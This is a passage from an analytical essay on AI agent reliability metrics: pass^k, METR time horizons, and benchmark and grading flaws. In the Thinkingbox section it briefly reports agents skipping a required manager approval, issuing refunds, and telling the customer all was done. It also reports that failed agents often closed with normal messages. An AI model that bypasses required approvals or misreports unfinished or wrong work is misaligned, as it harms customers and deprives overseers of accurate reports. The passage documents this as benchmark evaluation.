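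At any given average, pass^8 is higher when some tasks are harder than others, as on real benchmarks, so the table gives the largest possible gap. An agent that averages 99% can't have a gap of more than 6.7 points, however erratic it is. Whatever the mix of tasks, pass^8 starts below the average and both reach 100% if the agent becomes perfect, so pass^8 has to gain more points than the average does. Some catching up is therefore inevitable when models come close to solving a whole benchmark.

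Rabanser and colleagues grant that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. That is a good reason to keep measuring reliability separately, but it doesn't make reliability gaps measured at different average success rates comparable.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work that goes beyond fixing reported issues, reports each agent's average next to its pass^3 and treats a small gap between them as a sign of high consistency. But the gap can also be small because the average is low. An agent with a 5% chance of completing each task has an average of 5% and a pass^3 of about 0.01%, a gap of only five points, yet it rarely repeats a success.

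### The verdict depends on the scale

Researchers with both scores from both generations can still reach opposite conclusions about a trend gap, depending on how they measure improvement. They can use percentage points, the ratio of the new score to the old, the odds of success, or the failure rate, which for pass^8 is the chance of at least one failure in eight trials. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), so that multiplying the odds by a given factor always counts as the same amount of progress. The next table applies each scale to two steps by the agent for which all tasks are equally hard.

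| Scale | Average, 60% to 74% | pass^8, same step | Average, 90% to 99% | pass^8, same step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +14 | +7 | +9 | +49 |
| Ratio of scores | ×1.2 | ×5.4 | ×1.1 | ×2.1 |
| Odds of success | ×1.9 | ×5.8 | ×11 | ×16 |
| Failure rate | 35% lower | 7% lower | 90% lower | 86% lower |

Measured in percentage points, reliability lags average success in the first step and leads it in the second. On the ratio and odds scales it leads in both steps, and by failure rate it lags in both. For this kind of agent, the ratio, odds and failure-rate results hold at every average success rate, so a researcher who picked the scale after seeing the data could find whichever trend she preferred.

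In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton observe that reliability would reach 100% in three years if its trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this to happen, partly because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This seems reasonable, but it applies equally to accuracy. If it is right, comparing the two trends in percentage points can't show which is improving faster.

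Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale is the true one, because equal steps in a score need not be equal steps in ability. He finds that on METR's tasks, each doubling of the 50% horizon corresponds to roughly six points of total score. A doubling horizon and a slowly rising score can therefore describe the same results, even though the horizon may seem to be improving faster. Lewis also suggests that the importance of a gain depends on the job. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, while an agent that occasionally makes a scientific breakthrough could be transformative at almost any success rate.

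An airline that wants to know how many more of every hundred customers the new agent will serve correctly should look at the change in percentage points. If it employs people to repair the agent's mistakes, it can use the relative change in the failure rate to estimate how much of their work will disappear.

### Comparing like with like

Most of these problems go away when researchers compare agents with the same average. If two agents both average 60% but one has a pass^8 of 20% and the other 40%, the average can't explain the difference, and every scale puts them in the same order. To show that newer models are less consistent than their scores suggest, researchers would have to find that newer models have a lower pass^8 than older models with the same average.

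Reliability lags further behind average success in some agents than in others. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, *One Success Isn't Reliability* ranks GPT-6 Astra fifth by average success but second by pass^20. At least three models with higher average success than GPT-6 Astra were therefore less likely to succeed 20 times out of 20.

A new model rarely has the same average success rate as an old one on the same tasks. To compare their reliability at the same average, researchers can match a small recent model with a large older one, or plot pass^8 against average success for many models and check whether the newer ones sit higher or lower. Giving the new model harder tasks until its average falls to the old model's level is less convincing, because the harder set may contain a different mix of easy and impossible tasks.

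Another approach is to check whether each task's success rate has moved towards 0 or 1, since an average can hide many changes on individual tasks. When Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on 104 banking tasks before and after fine-tuning, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. Its observed success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on seven. The change was statistically significant at the 95% level on 46 tasks, with each task tested separately.

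An agent can succeed more often on a task without becoming more consistent. Raising its success rate from 20% to 50% makes it more useful but less predictable, while going from 80% to 100% improves both. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data, to compare the number of successes on each task under two settings. This can show that an agent succeeds more often on the same tasks, but it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

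The outcome consistency score used by Rabanser and colleagues depends partly on average success, although they designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0.04 if its average is 60% and 0.64 if its average is 90%. The score is therefore best compared between agents with similar averages.

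Researchers can also compare the agreement they observe between repeated trials with the agreement they would expect from the average success rate alone. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI models. If each model's chance of success had depended only on the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The models were therefore considerably more consistent than METR's curves imply. Because the figure pools all 26 models, it can't show whether newer models are more consistent than older ones, but the same calculation for each generation could.

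### Turning a horizon ratio into months

For horizons, a level gap converts easily into a calendar lag. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon has to double about 2.3 times to catch up with where the 50% horizon is now, since 2^2.3 is about 5. In general,

calendar lag = log₂(horizon ratio) × doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons double about every seven months. At that pace, a ratio of 5 means a lag of about 16 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which cuts the lag for the same ratio to about eight months. The lag can therefore halve without agents becoming any more consistent. Converting the ratio to a lag also assumes that the pace holds until the 80% horizon has caught up.

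Ord made this calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 4, or two doublings, which gives his figure of 14 months. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR later put the horizons at about 55 and 20 minutes. This modest revision lowers the ratio to 2.75 and the lag to about ten months.

If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length later but doubles at the same rate, so it stays the same number of doublings behind. Ord notes that the doubling times in the original METR data were almost identical, at 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80%. The gap in minutes still grows. Horizons of 60 and 12 minutes are 48 minutes apart, but after two doublings they are 192 minutes apart.

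For a trend gap, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would have to grow from one generation to the next. Lewis's figures for one pair of models seem to fit this pattern. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 40%. But he notes that the uncertainty is very large for horizons this long, and one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

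Researchers can also estimate the lag from dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits a separate line to each horizon against release date and calculates when each will reach a working day, week, month and year. The calendar lag at a given task length is the time between the two dates. The lag is the same at every length if the lines are parallel, and grows with task length if the 80% line is shallower. The paper repeats the fit on 10,000 resampled sets of models to get a range of dates, though this range doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

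Any test for a changing ratio also depends on how METR fits its curves. Both horizons come from one curve, so they aren't fully independent, as METR (2026) cautions. Their near-identical doubling times are therefore weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed METR's finding that a shared slope predicts better than separate ones. That is consistent with a constant ratio, but separate slopes may do worse only because there is too little data to estimate them well. A shared slope also fixes the ratio in advance, so researchers who use one can't detect a gap between the two trends.

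Corrections to the method can also change the ratio. When METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models fell by less. If a model's 80% horizon had stayed the same, a 20% cut in its 50% horizon would have reduced its ratio from 5 to 4, and its lag from 16 months to 14, assuming horizons double every seven months.

The ratio may also change with the length of the horizons, much as the gap between the average and pass^8 changes with the average. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, length makes little difference to how hard a task is for AI models. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent whose success rate fell from 80% to 50% between 2 and 30 minutes would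 have an unusually large ratio. The ratio would shrink once both horizons were past 30 minutes, even if the agent had become no more consistent.

Ord extends the conversion to higher success rates by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work a task would take a person. With a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon then reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon. The delay is about two years for the 90% horizon, four for the 99% horizon and six for the 99.9% horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months would roughly halve these delays. But all these estimates depend on failures on short tasks becoming rarer as horizons grow.

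## Repeated-trial scores from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

Ideally, researchers would test whether repeatable success has kept pace with average success by running each year's best agents many times on the same tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on τ-bench's retail tasks, with a pass^8 under 25%, but most later scores come from other benchmarks and use other values of k. Thinkingbox allows a better comparison because its developers at Microsoft ran 18 models twenty times each on the same 507 business tasks. The models range from OpenAI's o3-pro, released in 2025, to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Coding benchmarks cover a longer period but fewer models.

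### Coding agents since GPT-4

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a scaffold for coding agents, reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 software problems in SWE-bench Lite, with an average success rate of 17.94%. The paper gives pass@k instead of pass^k, but pass^k can be calculated from the pass@k scores. The chance that two trials both succeed is twice the average minus the chance that at least one succeeds. GPT-4's pass@2 was 23.89%, so its pass^2 was 2 × 17.94 − 23.89, or 12.0%. A similar calculation for five trials gives a pass^5 of about 7%. The next table shows this result beside those of two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified.

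| Agent | Benchmark | Average success | pass^5 | pass^5 as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 17.9% | about 7% | 41% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 15.5% | 45% |
| Devstral 2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 49.1% | 77% |

Devstral 2 retains a far larger share of its average score over five trials than GPT-4 did. Part of that difference follows automatically from its higher average, and the two benchmarks are different subsets of one larger collection. The table therefore can't show that coding agents became more consistent than their averages would predict, but it is evidence against the idea that their averages rose while their repeatable success did not improve.

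GPT-4's six runs also show that a model can get similar scores from run to run while solving different problems. Each run solved between 52 and 56 of the 300 problems, but GPT-4 solved 98 at least once, so a typical run solved only a little over half of those 98.

Total scores often vary more than this between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero, enough for two runs of the same agent to differ by at least two points about a third of the time.

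Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, awards partial credit and resets the software before every run. On a task about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen agent scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini agent scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third, so the Qwen agent ranked higher on the first run and the Gemini agent on the third. A Doubao agent was the most consistent of the three, scoring 0.10 every time, but it had the lowest average.

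### Faulty tasks in the airline tests

The airline half of τ-bench is poorly suited to tracking agents beyond 2024. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found faults in 24 of its 50 tasks. These include incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, Princeton's leaderboard page for the full set.

Agents must pass some of the 24 faulty tasks at least some of the time, because the best average on Princeton's page is 58.8%. If they always failed those tasks, neither pass^k nor the average could exceed 52%. On the 26 sound tasks, one agent in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* averages 83.1%. If the same agent scored the 58.8% on all 50 tasks, it passes about a third of its attempts at the faulty ones.

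How those passes are distributed has no effect on the average but a large effect on pass^k. Consider an agent that never fails a sound task:

| Results on the 24 faulty tasks | Average on all 50 | pass^8 on all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all 24 every time | 52% | 52% |
| Always passes 8, always fails 16 | 68% | 68% |
| Passes each one a third of the time | 68% | 52% |

For the agent in the last row, pass^8 is 16 points below the average score, and the test itself caused the whole gap. Ambiguous tasks can do this.

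Faults like these can also distort a trend. A few ambiguous tasks hardly affect the scores while agents still fail many sound ones. As agents improve, the ambiguous tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures, and pass^k levels off well below the average success rate. The two measures normally converge as an agent approaches perfection, but on a benchmark with ambiguous tasks they may never do so, and reliability will seem to have stalled.

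Dropping the faulty tasks solves this problem but makes the scores less precise. With 26 tasks, a pass^8 of 50% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so only very large differences between agents would be detectable.

### Eighteen models on the same business tasks

Thinkingbox has 507 tasks at five fictional organizations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The Microsoft post *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026) describes a traveler who wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager to approve such a change. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B skipped that step in 15 of its 20 attempts. It switched the room, issued a refund, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveler everything was done.

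For 477 of the tasks, the grader checks only the final database. The other 30 also require the agent's reply to meet a condition, such as not disclosing confidential information about a hotel. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports these results for 20 trials of every task:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
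| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 (20.1%) | 58 | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 (8.7%) | 77 | 11.8% |
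| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 18 (3.6%) | 78 | 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 (3.2%) | 80 | 4.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2% | 14 (2.8%) | 153 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 12 (2.4%) | 109 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 (13.8%) | 222 | 15.5% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 4 (0.8%) | 195 | 1.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 0 | 274 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0 | 359 | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0 | 378 | 0% |
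| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.2% | 0 | 504 | 0% |

Most published pass^20 scores are higher than the share of tasks that the model passed every time, because the researchers use the shortcut formula. This formula counts a task passed 19 times out of 20 as 0.36 of a task, while the unbiased formula counts it as zero. The researchers prefer the shortcut because it still distinguishes between weak models that passed few or no tasks in all 20 trials.

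The choice of formula affects comparisons between dates and models. In August 2026, *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, from Microsoft, reported a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4, or 128 of 507 tasks. By November the published figure was 30.62%, although the model's average and count of perfect records had not changed. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% equals 241 of 507 tasks, so it seems to follow the stricter formula. The counts of perfect records can be compared across all the models.

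Models with nearly the same average score can have very different numbers of perfect records. The averages of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K3 are within two points of one another, but GPT-6 Astra has 231 perfect records, Sonnet 102 and Kimi-K3 68. Claude Opus 5 has almost twice as many perfect records as GPT-5.4, although their averages are about one point apart, well within the margin of error.

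The differences are as striking among weaker models. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B all average about 33%, but Opus 4.6 completed 70 tasks in every trial, compared with 14 for GLM-5.1 and 12 for Qwen3.6-27B. Opus 4.6 also failed 222 tasks in every trial, far more than either of the other two.

### Successive models from the same companies

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences in training between companies. The next table shows the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials.

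| Company | Models | Average success | Passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | 32.1% to 66.5% | 13.8% to 47.5% |
| Moonshot | Kimi-K2.6 to Kimi-K3 | 37.7% to 57.4% | 3.2% to 13.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9% to 51.7% | 2.4% to 7.5% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro to GPT-5.2 | 19.3% to 46.3% | 0.8% to 8.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 46.3% to 65.4% | 8.7% to 25.2% |
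| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6-sol | 65.4% to 61.9% | 25.2% to 16.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-sol to GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% to 58.3% | 16.2% to 45.6% |

Both measures rise in the first five rows, and which one rises more again depends on the scale. In all five, the average gains more percentage points, though only slightly more for Anthropic, but the stricter score grows by a larger ratio. Kimi-K3's average, for example, is 1.5 times that of Kimi-K2.6, and it has more than four times as many perfect records.

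The last row doesn't have this ambiguity, because GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.6-sol but nearly three times as many perfect records. On any scale, it repeats its successes more consistently than expected from its average. But GPT-5.6-sol does worse than GPT-5.4 on both measures, so OpenAI's models did not become steadily more reliable on these tasks.

Anthropic's row also needs some caution because the results for Claude Opus 4.6 changed between Microsoft's August post and the November version of the paper. Its average fell from 37.9% to 32.1%, and the number of tasks it never passed rose from 152 to 222, but the number it passed in every trial stayed at 70. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is large with either average.

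Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are the main evidence that newer models can still be erratic. Both came out in the summer of 2026 and average more than 50%, yet Qwen3.8-27B has fewer perfect records than GPT-5.2, an older model whose average is five points lower. On this benchmark, only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra combine a high average with many perfect records, though GPT-6 Astra's average is somewhat lower than Claude Opus 5's.

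### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4

Even without the pass^20 scores, a reader could have suspected from the paper's main results that GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra's average had a larger standard error across tasks, at 2.03 points compared with 1.63 for GPT-5.4.

A larger standard error here suggests a more consistent agent, because the standard error grows as the success rates on individual tasks spread further from the average. The spread is greatest when the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task. At GPT-6 Astra's average, that would give a standard error of √(0.583 × 0.417 / 507), or 2.19 points, which is close to its actual 2.03. GPT-5.4 is much further from its maximum, with a standard error of 1.63 points out of a possible 2.11. If either model had the same success rate on every task, its standard error would be only about half a point.

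GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 trials on 378 of the 507 tasks, passing 231 every time and failing 147 every time. GPT-5.4 did so on only 173.

The standard errors also allow a rough estimate of pass^2, because the mean of the squared success rates equals the square of the average rate plus the variance of the rates. The estimate is about 55% for both models. GPT-5.4 leads by seven points on a single attempt at a random task, but the two models are about equal if they have to succeed at the task twice, and GPT-6 Astra is far ahead if they have to succeed twenty times.

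GPT-6 Astra's weakness is that it never completed 147 of the 507 tasks. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31, so it completed at least 116 of those 147 at least once. One possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra interprets some policies differently from the people who wrote the tasks. Each task has only one correct final database state, so an agent that always follows a different interpretation will fail every time, while an erratic agent will sometimes follow the accepted one by chance.

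### How much of the inconsistency comes from the test

Kimi-K3's short list of failures also limits how many of the benchmark's tasks can be impossible. Every model would fail a task with a wrong answer key that no agent could satisfy, so at most 31 of the 507 tasks, or 6%, can have this fault. In the airline tests, 48% of tasks had faults of some kind.

Technical errors are a smaller problem, but their effect grows over twenty trials. The researchers count a trial as failed if the connection to the model breaks down or the test software crashes. In a sample of 9,157 conversations from 15 of the models, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in a technical error. If such errors occurred at random, an agent that never made a mistake of its own would have a pass^20 of 87%.

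The simulated user, a small OpenAI model, also adds noise. The researchers had two language models check 19,390 of its messages for claims that neither its script nor the earlier conversation supported. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages. People who reviewed a sample of 60 flagged messages agreed with only about half of the flags, but they found no errors in 60 messages that the models had not flagged.

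In 1,000 sampled conversations per model, the checkers flagged about 300 of the simulated customer's messages to GPT-5.2, 53 to GPT-5.4 and nine to Claude Opus 5. If half of the flags were right and each of those messages ruined one attempt at random, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of about 58% at GPT-5.4's rate and 91% at Opus 5's. This overestimates the damage, because many of these messages probably did no harm. Still, part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.4, and part of GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2, may come from the simulated customer. The agents may also have caused some of the difference in flagged messages by asking questions that the script did not answer.

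Bad customer messages can't explain the weakest results. Kimi-K2.6 received only about 12 flagged messages in its 1,000 conversations, yet it succeeded on every attempt at just 16 tasks. The check did not include GPT-6 Astra or Kimi-K3.

The simulated customer is also easier to deal with than many real ones. Its instructions are to cooperate, stick to the facts and keep the same goal throughout. An agent that is erratic with this customer is unlikely to be steadier with people who misremember their booking number or change their minds.

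A company would not easily notice the failures by reading the agent's replies, either. In 81% of 79,853 failed trials from 12 models, the agent changed something in the database and then ended with a normal closing message. In 67%, the last tool call also returned no explicit error. The agent made an extra, unintended change in 43% of the failures.

### Everyday tasks on ShellBench

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 current models in *ShellBench* on 100 personal errands, such as choosing a restaurant, checking a bill or planning a trip. They derived the tasks from more than ten million real requests and supplied each with emails, spreadsheets and other files, some out of date. They ran nearly every model in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three trials per task in each setup, for 53,100 trials in total in November 2026.

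| Result of three trials | Average of all models and scaffolds | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All three passed | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| One or two passed | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| None passed | 38.8% | 24.9% |
| Average success | 44.4% | 62.5% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest average of the 12 models, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol are within 1.1 points of it. These gaps are too small to rank the three with confidence, because the average for a single model and scaffold typically had a standard deviation of two points between attempts.

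On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 is 78% of its average. It kept the same share through twenty trials on Thinkingbox, so it seems much less consistent on ShellBench. The grading may explain part of the difference. A language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026) concedes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between trials may come from the grader, because the grader judged each trial only once.

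ShellBench also counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion for its task, and half of the tasks graded by the language model have more than seven criteria. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required files.

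The scaffold had a large effect on whether agents met this requirement. GPT-6.1 Sol failed only this requirement in eight of nine attempts with the Codex scaffold and in one of nine with OpenClaw. The agents chose a correct place to eat 98% of the time, so they were highly reliable for someone who needed only that, but anyone who needed the sources for an expense claim would have had to check nearly every answer.

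## How the 80% horizon has moved against the 50% horizon

METR has estimated time horizons for models as old as GPT-2 (2019), so horizons cover a longer period than any set of repeated-trial scores. If agents' high-reliability work has improved more slowly than their average success, the horizon ratio (the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon) should have grown from one generation to the next. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's results suggested that the ratio was growing fast.

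### The figures by task suite

METR's figures come in several versions, so ratios are best compared within one version. In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one and acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The original figures for o3 and GPT-5 below come from METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

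| Version | Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | o3, April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5.1 |
| 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
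| 1.1, before correction | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 4 min | 29 s | about 8 |
| 1.1, before correction | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| 1.1, corrected | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 53 min | about 50 min | about 6 |
| 1.1, corrected | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

The corrected 80% figure for Opus 4.5 is calculated from Lewis's observation that the 80% horizon grew by about 40% between the two Opus models.

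### Claude Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had published, and far longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released the same month. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, five minutes shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

In the original figures, the evidence that the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon is fragile because it depends heavily on which model the comparison ends with. Over the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months and the 80% horizon about every eleven. If the comparison ends instead with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in the same month as Opus 4.5, the doubling times are about six and eight months.

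METR attributed the gap to Opus 4.5's relatively strong results on longer tasks, which flattened its fitted curve. The model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but on about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. METR's logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it fits results like these best when it falls slowly, which gives a large ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. Halving the task length multiplied the predicted odds of success by 1.5 for Opus 4.5 and by 1.8 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

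The 50% figure was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said its suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. If the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that interval and the 80% horizon were unchanged, Opus 4.5's ratio would be 4, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Later estimates removed much of the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons. On the larger suite, METR's estimate of the 80% horizon rose to 42 minutes, according to a METR researcher's comment on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data. The March correction raised it to about 50 minutes. The 50% horizon stayed near five hours throughout, so the ratio between the two fell from almost 11 to about 6, although the model had not changed.

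### Opus 4.6 and a handful of long tasks

Opus 4.6 reopened the question. Even after the correction, its ratio was about 10, up from about 6 for Opus 4.5.

Some of that increase probably reflects how the model improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software tasks in the suite that METR estimates take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. When an agent begins to succeed occasionally on day-long tasks, its 50% horizon rises much more than its 80% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

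A few tasks also account for much of the rise. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it had never made public, about 85% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning engineering tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%.

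Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimization problems, which make up RE-Bench. Still, without the public tasks, the 50% horizon grew by only about half between the two Opus models, close to the 40% growth of the 80% horizon on the full suite. The comparison is imperfect because most recent models' 80% horizons also drop somewhat when METR removes the public tasks, but it shows little widening of the gap between the two horizons apart from the effect of a handful of tasks.

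### The trend since 2024

METR considers the trends in the 80% and 50% horizons very similar. In its original data, both horizons doubled about every seven months, and their doubling times differed by only a day.

The larger suite shows a similar pattern over the two years before the correction. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 14.5 hours, and the 80% horizon from 29 seconds to 63 minutes. Over those 23 months, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.0 months on average and the 80% horizon every 3.3 months. This comparison uses only two models, and the later one has the largest ratio in the table, so a fit to all the models would probably show an even smaller difference in doubling time.

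Progress between those two points was uneven. METR's revised figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon below 3. Compared with the figures for the two Opus models, this means the 80% horizon grew faster than the 50% horizon until early 2025, then only about half as fast over the following year. A comparison that starts in February 2025 therefore shows a clear gap between the two trends, while one that starts a year earlier shows almost none. The later period deserves some weight because it covers the newest models, but the suite also ran short of long tasks during that period.

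By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. It used new, harder tasks for its next estimates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours at a ratio of 5 and 2.7 hours at a ratio of 10. This difference matters a great deal to someone deciding which jobs to give to an agent today, but it matters less for a forecast because the two figures are only one doubling apart, or 3.6 months at the current pace.

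### How much depends on the curve

METR's March note shows how much both horizons depend on the way it fits its curves.

The mistake METR corrected that month was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models, raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The error therefore inflated the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon most for the newest models, which made the 80% horizon appear to be falling behind. Correcting it cut Opus 4.6's ratio from 13.8 to about 10.

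Failures on easy tasks have a larger effect. Under a steep logistic curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute. If it fails a few, the fitting procedure flattens the curve to make those failures less improbable, which also lowers the predicted success rate on tasks of an hour or two. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from about 10 to less than 5.

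More than half of Opus 4.6's ratio therefore came from its failures on short tasks. Those failures matter to anyone who wants a dependable agent, but the 80% horizon is a poor way to report them because it suggests that the agent has trouble with two-hour tasks when part of the trouble is with two-minute ones. The raw failure rate on short tasks is a better measure of simple errors.

METR also tried about a dozen other ways of turning the results into a success curve. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others gave the curve thicker tails or replaced the formula with a rolling average over tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to one model, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would shrink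 from 10, for example, to a little over 3.

When METR tested the methods on unseen tasks, using a single slope for all models gave the best predictions, but several of the other methods did about as well as the standard one. These tests therefore don't establish which 80% horizon is right.

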